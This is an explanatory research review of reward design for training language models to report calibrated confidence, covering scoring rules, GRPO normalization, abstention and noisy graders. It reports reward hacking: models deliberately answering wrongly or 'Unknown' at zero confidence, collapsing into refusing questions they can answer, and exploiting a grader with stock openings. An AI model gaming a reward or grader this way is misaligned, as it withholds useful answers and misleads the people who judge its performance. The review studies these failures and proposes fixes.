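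Under fair odds, a model that reports its true chance of being right gains nothing on average from a slight change in c. When a truthful model reports c = 0.8, its right answers are four times as common as its wrong ones, so a slight increase in c must lose four times as much on a wrong answer as it gains on a right one. If it lost only three times as much, a model with an 80% chance of being right would gain by overstating its confidence. In general, the slope of the average reward in c must be zero at c = p, so p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p) = 0. The right direction makes this point a maximum rather than a minimum.

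Those two conditions concern the reported confidence, while the condition that being right is never penalized concerns the answer. Differentiating the honest reward p · f(p) + (1 − p) · g(p) gives f(p) − g(p) plus two terms that cancel because of fair odds. More skill therefore raises the reward as long as a correct answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f rises with c and g falls, the gap is narrowest at c = 0, so a designer only has to check it there.

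For the weighted Brier reward, f(0) = 1 − k and g(0) = 0, so the reward is safe if k is at most 1. RLCR uses k = 1, the largest safe weight on the Brier score. For the log score, f(c) contains ln c, which falls without limit as c approaches 0, so no finite bonus for correctness is large enough to make the reward safe. The binary correctness reward passes all three tests, but only in a weak sense. It never rewards a deliberate error, but it ignores stated confidence, so a model gains nothing by reporting its confidence either truthfully or falsely.

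Damani and colleagues had earlier proved this for rewards that combine a scoring rule with a fixed bonus for a correct answer. The new theorem also covers bonuses that vary with the stated confidence.

### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each of these rewards. In their HotpotQA-Modified dataset, easy questions keep both paragraphs needed to answer them, medium questions keep one, and hard questions keep neither. DeepMath and BigMath contain math problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

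| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary correctness | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Brier or log score alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

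With the Brier or log score alone as the reward, the model stopped giving right answers altogether. Its ECE on BigMath was 0.005, which looks excellent. Even that small error arose only because the experiment converted a stated confidence of 0 to 0.005.

Raising the Brier weight from 1 to 2 reduced the number of right answers by about a sixth on the easy HotpotQA questions, 44% on the medium ones and more than half on the hard ones. The formula predicts this pattern, because the model more often has less than an even chance of answering harder questions correctly. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The log score rewards giving up over a wider range of success probabilities, and it reduced accuracy more.

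The formula predicts the mathematics results less well. On the hard BigMath problems, the model was right about a third of the time, so it must have had less than an even chance on many of them, yet a weight of 2 did not lower its accuracy. On DeepMath, the same reward eliminated correct answers even on the easy problems, although a model trained with the binary reward solves 53% of those and must have a better than even chance on some. So models sometimes don't exploit an unsafe reward, and training sometimes eliminates correct answers even where the reward favors them. Tan and colleagues leave the reasons to future work. They also note that Damani and colleagues had tried unsafe rewards without showing clear evidence of hacking.

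### When giving up is what the developer wants

Answering "unknown" with a confidence of 0 is an abstention. With a weight of 2, the model gets a higher expected reward by abstaining whenever its chance of being correct is below 50%, as it would with an abstention credit of 0.5. Some of the 19 points of accuracy lost on the medium HotpotQA questions may therefore have come from guesses that a cautious user would rather not see.

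Tan and colleagues show how to deliberately build an incentive to answer wrongly. The designer picks a probability q, then subtracts a constant f(q) from a safe reward's value for right answers and another, g(q), from its value for wrong ones. Applied to RLCR, the change makes an honest attempt worth (p − q)² on average, where p is the model's chance of being right, and a deliberate error worth q². The attempt earns more only if p is above 2q, so a designer who wants abstention below 50% should set q to 0.25. Tan and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe q itself as the point below which abstaining is better.

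A separate credit for abstaining is still the cleaner solution, because these rewards score an invented answer with a confidence of 0 the same as an honest "Unknown". The invented answer could easily mislead a user who doesn't see the confidence.

### A log score that behaved, and a safe rule that didn't

The log score becomes usable if the model can't state a confidence too close to 0. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the model wrote a whole number from 0 to 100, and the program converted it to a confidence between 1/202 and 201/202. They also cut the weight of the log score to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. At the lowest confidence, a correct answer then earns 0 and a wrong one −0.001, so the correct answer still scores slightly higher. Shuford, Albert and Massengill had described a truncated logarithmic score in 1966.

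With this reward, accuracy stayed close to that of the binary reward everywhere, and on DeepMath it was the highest of any reward tested. But the smaller weight made the model's confidence less informative. On BigMath, average confidence fell only from 0.82 on easy problems to 0.62 on hard ones, while accuracy fell from 95% to 31%. Under the unsafe full-weight log score, average confidence fell further, from 0.77 to 0.33, and accuracy was only a few points lower, at 94% on easy problems and 27% on hard ones.

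Another reward, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid, meets all three conditions but still did badly on DeepMath. It gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its accuracy on DeepMath was 33% on easy problems, 23% on medium ones and 29% on hard ones, compared with 53%, 39% and 42% for the binary reward. On the other datasets it lost less than 3 points.

The theorem can't explain this loss because it compares deliberate errors with attempts whose stated confidence is accurate, and a model early in training usually misstates its chances of being right. Suppose a model states 0.99 confidence on problems it gets right half the time. Under the hybrid, it receives 0.99 for a right answer and −3.6 for a wrong one, an average of −1.3, so it would gain 1.3 by giving up and receiving 0. Under RLCR, the same model averages about 0.01 and gains nothing by giving up.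 This may be why the hybrid did worse, but nobody has tested this explanation, and the same reward caused no such problem on BigMath, where the model also began very overconfident.

### Safe rewards as averages of abstention tests

There is a more intuitive way to see what makes a reward safe. The RLCR reward, as described earlier, is an average of abstention tests over many thresholds, and the same construction works with other weights. If threshold t has weight w(t), and a program submits the model's answer at every threshold below the stated confidence c, the total rewards are

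f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt.

The factor t/(1 − t) is the penalty for an error at threshold t, and the integrals stop at c because the program abstains at every higher threshold and scores 0 there. RLCR's weight, w(t) = 2(1 − t), cancels the 1 − t in the second integral, which leaves −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c². A reward built this way gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. A model that states c = p answers at exactly the thresholds where answering has a positive expected score. If p rises, the expected score increases at each of those thresholds and becomes positive at some higher ones, whereas a deliberate error can never score more than 0.

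Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward has this form, possibly with fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers, provided the amount for right answers is at least as large as the amount for wrong ones. The binary correctness reward consists only of such a fixed amount. The unsafe rewards violate this condition. The Brier score alone equals the RLCR reward, which is a series of sensible tests, minus 1 point for every correct answer. Correctness plus a Brier score of weight 2 counts the same tests twice and also subtracts 1 point for every correct answer.

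### Which decisions does a rule weight?

The idea of building a scoring rule from decisions goes back to a theorem M. J. Schervish published in 1989. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) explains it with the decision whether to carry an umbrella. Alice loses 1 unit of well-being if she carries an umbrella in the rain, 2 if she carries it on a dry day, 4 if it rains and she has none, and nothing if it is dry and she has none. She should take the umbrella if her probability of rain is above 2/5. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally good for this decision because both lead her to take it. A more accurate probability helps only if it moves her to the right side of a threshold.

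Alice doesn't know which decisions she will face, so she can score a probability by averaging its consequences over all the decisions she might face. By Schervish's theorem, such an average is always a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if every range of decision thresholds has some weight. Apart from some uninteresting exceptions, all proper rules arise in this way, so choosing a proper rule means choosing how much weight to give each decision.

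Equal weight on every threshold gives the Brier score. A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows rapidly towards both ends, gives the log score. A weight concentrated around 0.5 gives the *spherical score*, another standard proper rule. Levinstein uses fire insurance as an example of a decision near one end. A homeowner who thinks the chance of a fire is 1% should pay much more for cover than one who thinks it is 0.01%. That difference has a large effect on the log score but very little on the Brier score. The log score is still not a perfect fit, because nobody acts differently on a chance of one in a million than on one in ten million.

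Likewise, someone looking for ideas will use a language model's answer that has a 20% chance of being right, so only the low thresholds matter to them. A pharmacist checking a dose might want a 99.9% chance, and a rule that hardly distinguishes 99% from 99.9% is of little use to them.

"Equal weight" can mean two things in this literature, depending on whether decisions are first scaled to the same total stakes. Levinstein scales them before averaging, so equal weight gives the Brier score. The abstention tests above are unscaled, and their stakes grow with the threshold, since an error loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. Weighting these tests equally gives the Brier-log hybrid, which Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) derived this way in *BAS* as a measure for comparing models.

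### Why some safe rules lean one way

Under every strictly proper rule, a model does best on average by reporting its true chance of being right, but the rules differ in how much they penalize other reports. Let m(t) be the weight on threshold t after scaling the stakes. A model that states c when its true chance is p makes the wrong decision at every threshold between the two, and its average loss is the sum of |t − p| · m(t) over that range. If m(t) increases with t, overstating by 0.2 leads to a larger loss than understating by 0.2, because the thresholds above p have more weight than those below it. The reverse is true if m(t) decreases with t.

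Tan and colleagues define two families of safe rewards on this principle. Those they call Overconfidence-k put more weight on low thresholds as k grows, and those they call Underconfidence-k put more on high ones. The hybrid is the extreme case of underconfidence. These are the average losses for missing by 0.2:

| Reward | True 0.3, states 0.1 | True 0.3, states 0.5 | True 0.7, states 0.5 | True 0.7, states 0.9 |
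|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.048 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| RLCR (Brier, k = 1) | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.024 | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.130 |
| Log score | 0.154 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.154 |

Under Overconfidence-4, overstating confidence always lowers the expected score less than understating it by the same amount. Under the hybrid, the reverse is always true. Under the log score, it depends on the true probability. Because the log score penalizes reports near 0 or 1, overstating lowers the expected score more when the true probability is 0.7, and understating lowers it more when the true probability is 0.3.

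A model with exact estimates of its chances of being correct would have no reason to overstate or understate its confidence. Real models' estimates are uncertain, so they do better to err in the direction the rule penalizes less. On BigMath, training produced roughly the expected order, with some exceptions among the rules in the middle. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 32 points with the binary reward, 18 with Overconfidence-1000, 4 with Overconfidence-4, 2 with RLCR and less than 1 with the hybrid. With Underconfidence-4, it was 4 points below accuracy. The trend also appeared with Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format.

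A developer might choose a rule for its bias, such as one that favours understated confidence for a medical assistant. But on DeepMath, the rules that favoured understatement also gave the lowest accuracy. On the easy problems, accuracy was 49% with Underconfidence-4 and 33% with the hybrid, compared with 53% with Overconfidence-4.

### The hybrid as a test of finished models

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues used the hybrid score to grade twelve models prompted to state their confidence. A model that declined every question would score 0. A negative score therefore means that, averaged over all thresholds, a user would do better to ignore the model than to rely on its stated confidence. All twelve models scored below 0 on SimpleQA. On competition mathematics, GPT-4o got 11.7% of problems right and scored −5.06, while OpenAI's open model GPT-oss got 75% right and scored 0.57.

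A score as low as −5.06 depends heavily on the last few digits of the model's confidence. A wrong answer scores −3.6 at a confidence of 0.99, −5.9 at 0.999 and minus infinity at 1, so an evaluator has to cap the confidence, and the choice of cap affects the average. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses the same measure for AI agents, warns that a single wrong answer with near-certain confidence can dominate the score. The Brier penalty for that answer can't exceed 1. The Brier score is therefore better for comparing typical behaviour, while the hybrid is better for exposing rare, very confident mistakes.

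### Training on the averaged test

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first put a random threshold t in each prompt and trained Qwen3-4B with the matching penalty for errors. The model's behavior hardly changed with the threshold, and it declined to answer too often even when errors carried no penalty. So the researchers instead had the model state a confidence and averaged the reward over all thresholds.

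Two sets of weights were tried. Equal weight on scaled decisions gave the RLCR reward. Extra weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, with the very ends cut off, gave a clipped log score. At the lowest allowed confidence, this score gives a reward of 0 whether the answer is right or wrong. At the highest, it gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with the reward rising or falling in between. Cutting off the ends makes the score safe, because the log score's weight near a threshold of 0 would otherwise add up to infinity.

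Training used mathematics problems, and testing used BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. Calibration error here is a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Confidence when right ÷ confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 1.1 |
| Binary correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
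| RLCR reward | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 2.2 |
| Clipped log reward | 36.4% | 0.85 | 0.17 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 1.2 |

The last column restates their main measure more simply. They divided the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, by the same ratio when the model answers everything, and took the logarithm. An answer with confidence c passes a fraction c of the thresholds, so the measure before the logarithm equals the average confidence on right answers divided by the average on wrong ones.

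Neither reward reduced accuracy. A small model trained this way separated its right and wrong answers better than GPT-5 did, though it solved far fewer problems. It is less clear which reward is better. The clipped log reward has the larger ratio, but a model could increase that ratio just by understating its confidence on hard problems, so a larger ratio doesn't mean better calibration. RLCR had the higher AUROC on BeyondAIME and on two easier competition sets. The two models also used different training algorithms, because the clipped log reward was more stable with GRPO, and the different algorithms may explain some of the difference in results.

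The improvement only partly carried over to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 and its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu, Liu and colleagues describe this as on a par with some frontier models, and the calibration error did match Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so a calibration error of 0.46 means its stated confidence still averaged around 0.5. Its Brier penalty was 0.34, and stating a confidence of 0.06 for every answer would have reduced that to 0.06.

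They also had the model state a confidence for each step of a solution, although the program could check only the final answer. One version multiplied the step confidences and scored the product. The product can be accurate even when the step confidences are not. For example, ten steps at 0.8 each multiply to 0.11, which is a reasonable confidence for a bad solution, even though every step is rated fairly safe. Another version scored only the lowest step confidence, which gives the model an incentive to identify its weakest step. With GPT-5 judging the individual steps, this version reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the product and 0.62 before training.

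## Why can training miss the optimum that the reward promises?

Training may miss the best policy even when a theorem identifies it, because training takes many small steps and estimates each one from a handful of sampled responses. The algorithm also rescales the rewards before using them, and GRPO's rescaling can erase the part of the reward meant to teach caution.

### What GRPO's division removes

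Suppose a group contains only two different rewards, a gap D apart, and a share h of the responses gets the higher one. The higher reward is then (1 − h)D above the average, the lower one is hD below it, and the standard deviation is D√(h(1 − h)). Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, cancels D and leaves advantages of

√((1 − h)/h) for the higher reward and −√(h/(1 − h)) for the lower one.

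These depend only on how many responses got each reward, not on the size of the gap between them. The next table compares error penalties of 1 and 9 in two groups of eight responses. A correct answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0.

| Group | Response | Divided, penalty 1 | Divided, penalty 9 | Undivided, penalty 1 | Undivided, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 abstain, 2 wrong | Abstain | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.25 | +2.25 |
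| | Wrong | −1.73 | −1.73 | −0.75 | −6.75 |
| 4 right, 2 wrong, 2 abstain | Right | +0.90 | +0.65 | +0.75 | +2.75 |
| | Abstain | −0.30 | +0.42 | −0.25 | +1.75 |
| | Wrong | −1.51 | −1.72 | −1.25 | −7.25 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 9 doesn't change the divided advantages in the first group. It does change them in the second group, because that group contains all three outcomes. Two thirds of the attempted answers there are right, which is enough to justify answering at a penalty of 1 but not at 9, so the advantage for abstaining goes from negative to positive.

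The distortion is worst when a model rarely answers. A group of eight then usually contains at most one answer, and that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. If such answers are right 60% of the time, their average advantage is +0.53, so training encourages them even when the penalty is 9 and each answer loses 3 points on average. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that in this situation GRPO in effect replaces every penalty with a penalty of 1, which moves the threshold for answering to 50%.

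### Why a threshold in the prompt had no effect

This problem can explain why Wu, Liu and colleagues could not train a model to follow a random threshold t given in the prompt. Their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, used GRPO with an error penalty of t/(1 − t). The model could learn what t meant only if different penalties led to different updates. Wu, Liu and colleagues attributed the failure to noise from training on the whole range of thresholds at once. Mohamadi and colleagues had similar trouble and suspected that one model lacks the capacity to handle every penalty.

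He and colleagues at ByteDance Seed reproduced the failure and counted the outcomes in each group. Groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer. Late in training, most groups contained a single outcome, which gives the model no learning signal, and most of the rest contained two. Doubling the group size to 16 did not help. On mathematics problems it preserved more groups with all three outcomes, but the model still largely ignored the threshold, so a shortage of such groups may not be the whole explanation.

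Their own method, RLEC, subtracts the group's average but does not divide. The full penalty then reaches the update, which creates a new problem. At t = 0.99 an error loses 99 points, so a few such errors can swamp everything else in the batch. RLEC therefore trains on thresholds up to 0.9 and multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ. This factor is positive and the same for every outcome, so the best policy is still to answer exactly when p is above t. Over the course of training, b rises steadily from 0 to 1:

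| Threshold | Right / wrong at the start (b = 0) | Halfway (b = 0.5) | At the end (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.5 | 1 / −1 | 0.71 / −0.71 | 0.5 / −0.5 |
| t = 0.9 | 1 / −9 | 0.32 / −2.85 | 0.1 / −0.9 |

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions and tested it on eight test sets. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with the binary reward, TruthRL's fixed penalty or Explicit Risk Thresholding hardly responded to the threshold. When the RLEC model had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for the model trained with the binary reward.

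So the model responds to the threshold but doesn't fully meet it. At a threshold of 0.9, at least 90% of its answers should be right. Most of the shortfall comes from obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy among answered questions averaged 38 percentage points below the threshold. On competition mathematics, accuracy generally met the threshold, even when the researchers changed it in steps of 0.01.

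The strongest evidence for their explanation is that restoring the division made the model ignore the threshold again. The choice of b also mattered. With b fixed at 0, the model distinguished between thresholds, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training. With b fixed at 1, it barely distinguished between them. Every value of b has the same best policy, so these differences must come from the training process. But He and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

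They also compared RLEC with an RLCR model, using a program to withhold the RLCR model's answer when its stated confidence was below the threshold t. They gave each right answer 1 − t points and each wrong one −t, and averaged the scores over thresholds. RLCR scored higher with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214), and RLEC scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.261 against 0.236). With the smaller model, RLCR fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 0.090, against 0.013 for RLEC, but this is probably a sign of caution, not overconfidence. The measure counts accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, so a model that never states a confidence of 0.9 or more would have a shortfall of 0.9 at that threshold. Its average over the ten thresholds would then be 0.09 even if it met the requested accuracy at the other nine.

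### The same division makes forecasts overconfident

Dividing by the standard deviation can also make training favor the wrong forecast, even under a strictly proper scoring rule. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group consists of two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. The higher forecast scores better if the event happens, and the lower one scores better if it doesn't. With only two responses, the advantages after division are always +1 and −1, so the forecast of 0.9 gets an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, while the correct forecast of 0.7 gets −0.4.

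Without the division, the Brier score gives the forecast of 0.9 an advantage of +0.04 when the event happens and −0.16 when it doesn't. The average is −0.02, so training favors the true probability. For any two forecasts, division gives the higher one an average advantage of 2p − 1, where p is the true probability. This is also the slope of the expected absolute-error score, an improper rule under which the best report is always 0 or 1.

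*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports this effect in training and derives an approximation for larger groups. The more the scores for an outcome vary among the forecasts, the more division shrinks them. When forecasts cluster above 0.5, their scores vary more if the event doesn't happen, so division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. The penalty shrinks further as the forecasts rise, which pushes them higher.

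The first experiment used artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and a minimal model that chose a number from 0.01 to 0.99. With the log score and standard GRPO, the model learned to state 0.99 for every category above 50% and 0.01 for every category below it. If the true probabilities were spread evenly, this would give an ECE of about 0.24, and the measured value was 0.239. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, ECE was 0.002. Accuracy was 75% in both cases because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the miscalibration.

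In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether turning down one gene would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. The outcomes came from real laboratory results.

| Algorithm | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO, which uses a separate critic | 0.038 | 0.72 |

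Three of the four algorithms produced well-calibrated forecasts, so reinforcement learning itself was not the problem. All the runs used the log score. Bereket and Leskovec also calculated the advantages for the Brier score and found a similar bias, but they did not train a model with that score.

Question answering is less exposed to this bias because different responses to a question can have different outcomes. But when a model gives the same answer every time, the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, as in forecasting. Division would then favor higher confidence on any kind of question the model usually gets right. Tan and colleagues trained without the division, so this bias can't explain the differences they found between rewards. Leaving out the division seems to do little harm, since in He and colleagues' test with the binary reward, the model got 58.5% right with it and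 58.2% without.

### How a model can fall silent

Training on error penalties can go wrong even without the division. Suppose a model answers a question with probability a, and an answer scores m points on average, so the expected score is am. Training adjusts a number z behind this probability, with a = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of the expected score in z is

a(1 − a) · m.

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Once a model has almost stopped answering, training therefore does very little to make it start again, even on questions where m is positive.

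The KL penalty that developers often add to discourage drift from the starting model may not prevent such a collapse. The penalty's slope is its weight times a(1 − a) · (z − z₀), where z₀ is the starting value of z. Che and colleagues point out that this slope contains the same vanishing factor, a(1 − a), as the reward's slope, so the penalty's pull back toward the starting model fades along with the reward's.

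A model can reach this state because it uses the same parameters for different questions. In one of Che and colleagues' simulations, the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the other half, and an error loses 4.5 points. Answering an easy question gains 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4, so the best policy is to answer only the easy ones. But training may first lower the model's tendency to answer any question, because the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones. The model can then stop answering the easy questions too. As this happens, its average reward rises from −1.48 towards 0, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

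Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, making the first token a choice between answering and refusing. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right at least 94% of the time. In control runs, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. They used RLOO for these runs, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so that division cannot be the cause.

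The collapse isn't always permanent. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model stayed nearly silent for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, mostly on questions where answering raised the expected reward. Mohamadi and colleagues' model also went silent temporarily with a penalty of 10, which may have been a milder case.

Not every penalty for wrong answers makes training miss the optimum. In Che and colleagues' analysis, this happens only when answering every question loses points on average and the questions share a limited set of parameters. They argue that TruthRL may have avoided this because its penalty was only 1 and its training questions came with retrieved documents, so answering everything may not have lost points. They designed their own training mixtures so that answering everything would lose points on average.

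One proposed fix removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, and when people use the model, a program withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold. The reward is 1 minus the squared gap between confidence and outcome, plus α if the answer is correct.

Che and colleagues recommend an α above 1 and used α = 2, which is equivalent to halving the weight of the Brier score. For an honest model, the average reward rises with p at a rate of α − 1 + 2p. RLCR has α = 1, so the rate is 2p. On a question with a 5% chance of success, RLCR therefore rewards a small improvement a tenth as much as the binary reward does. This may be one reason RLCR tends to lose a little accuracy, but nobody has tested that explanation.

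With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it answered at the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. Its Brier penalty fell from 0.27 to 0.22. But a simple classifier read the model's confidence from its internal activations, so the result may not carry over to confidence that a model writes out. A model samples the number it writes, so if it almost never writes 0.3, it gets few chances to learn when 0.3 is right. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that a grader's signal can train written confidence only through this kind of sampling, and proposes reading the confidence in a way that allows direct gradients.

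### Do accuracy and calibration pull against each other?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain RLCR's lost accuracy differently in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They argue that in an overconfident model, the update that raises accuracy opposes the update that improves calibration. Their proof assumes that average confidence exceeds accuracy and that right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

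Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, with confidence 0.95, and wrongly the other half, with confidence 0.85. Its average confidence of 0.90 is already too high. Making the right response more common raises both accuracy and average confidence, while making the wrong response more common lowers both.

However, the proof is incomplete because it treats accuracy as fixed when it calculates the calibration update, although accuracy changes with the model. If the right response becomes 60% of the total, average confidence rises from 0.90 to 0.91 while accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The gap between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.31, so calibration improves too. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so favoring right responses this way cannot raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy. Once the calculation includes the change in accuracy, there is no conflict for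 any loss that depends only on the size of the gap.

RLCR can also interfere with reasoning in a simpler way, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose a model answers a question correctly four times, stating 0.9 confidence three times and 0.3 once. The RLCR rewards are 0.99 and 0.51, so the response stating 0.3 falls 0.36 below the average. Training then discourages that response's correct reasoning along with its low confidence.

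Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, prevents this by calculating two advantages. One depends on correctness and applies only to the reasoning and answer, and the other depends on the confidence reward and applies only to the confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and averaged the results over five test sets:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 60.4% | 0.248 (from token probabilities) |
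| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate advantages | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO recovered the accuracy that RLCR lost, and its calibration was only slightly better than RLCR's. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, accuracy was 32.0% with the binary reward, 26.7% with RLCR and 31.4% with DCPO. So separating the advantages seems to help, even though the proof of a conflict is incomplete.

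DCPO's confidence reward can also favor confidence that is too high or too low. The reward is −|c − T|, where c is the stated confidence and the target T is halfway between the response's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the group that is correct. The average absolute gap is smallest when c is the median of T, not its mean. If the model's chance of being right, p, is 0.7 and the group is large, T is 0.85 for a right response and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its response is right does best to state 0.85, which gives an average gap of 0.15, compared with 0.21 for an honest 0.7. When p is 0.3, the best report is 0.15.

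Tan and colleagues note that this reward is not a proper scoring rule. When the target is only the response's own outcome, the reward is the absolute-error score. Squaring the gap between the confidence and the target T would make the reward proper, because the average of T is p.

The measurements did not match this theory. Using only the group's share correct gave an ECE of 0.209, worse than the 0.138 from using only the response's own outcome, even though honest reports are close to optimal when the group's share is used. The flaw may be hard to see on competition problems, because if a model solves a given problem nearly always or nearly never, a report of 1 or 0 is close to the truth.

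### What confidence is best when the grader makes mistakes?

So far the outcomes have been correct, but graders make mistakes. Suppose a grader accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share d of right ones, at random. The probability that it accepts an answer is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − d)p.

A proper scoring rule scores confidence against the grade, so the best report is the probability that the grader marks the answer correct, rather than p, the probability that it is correct. If the grader flips a fraction ε of all grades, the best report is ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which pulls every confidence towards 0.5.

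Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives. A language model used as the grader had rates of 16.2% and 33.6%. If these errors were random, the best reports would be:

| Success probability p | 10% of grades flipped | Rule-based checker | Language model as grader |
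|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

With the language model as grader, 39% of answers that are almost certainly wrong would pass, so the reward would favor giving them a confidence of nearly 0.4. Measuring calibration with the same grader would not reveal this overconfidence, because the confidence would match the pass rate.

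The choice of answer is more robust. Under RLCR, the average reward for the best report is the square of the acceptance probability, which still rises with p as long as a + d is below 1. The most likely answer is therefore still the best one, although the signal in its favor is weaker. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed on 40% of training questions, compared with 75.9% when none were reversed, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

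Abstention training is more fragile. A model trained with threshold t should answer when the chance of acceptance is above t, or equivalently when p is above (t − a)/(1 − a − d). With the rule-based checker and t = 0.9, p would have to exceed 1.004, which is impossible, so the model maximizes its expected reward by never answering. Even an answer that is certain to be correct would lose 0.04 points on average, because the checker rejects slightly more than one in ten correct answers and each rejection loses 9 points.

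If the error rates are known, a developer can undo the distortion by subtracting a from the stated confidence and dividing the result by 1 − a − d. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to image-style classifiers, using labels with a known flip rate to estimate the true accuracy in each confidence bin.

Real errors are rarely so uniform. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 0.6% of the correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems but 49% of those to the hardest, so a single correction can't fix both. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are worse. In one study, the grader was a language model that tended to accept stock openings. After training, 94% of the responses consisted of the words "Thought Process:". If a scoring rule were added, the trained model could earn full marks by stating a confidence of 1, because the grader would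 almost certainly accept its response.

### Is the reward or the optimizer at fault?

Some of these failures would remain even if training found the policy with the highest average reward, because the reward itself is wrong. Better training makes these failures worse. In the other cases, the reward favors the right behavior but training doesn't reach it.

| Failure | At fault | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
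| Deliberate wrong answers with low confidence | Reward | A safe combination of correctness and scoring rule |
| Exaggerated confidence under an absolute gap | Reward | A squared gap |
| Confidence that matches the grader's mistakes | Reward | A better grader, or a correction for known error rates |
| Ignoring a threshold in the prompt | Optimizer | No division, with bounded penalties |
| Forecasts pushed to 0.01 or 0.99 | Optimizer | No division |
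| Refusing questions the model can answer | Optimizer | Compulsory answers with a trained confidence |
| Discouraging correct reasoning because of a poor confidence | Optimizer | Separate advantages |

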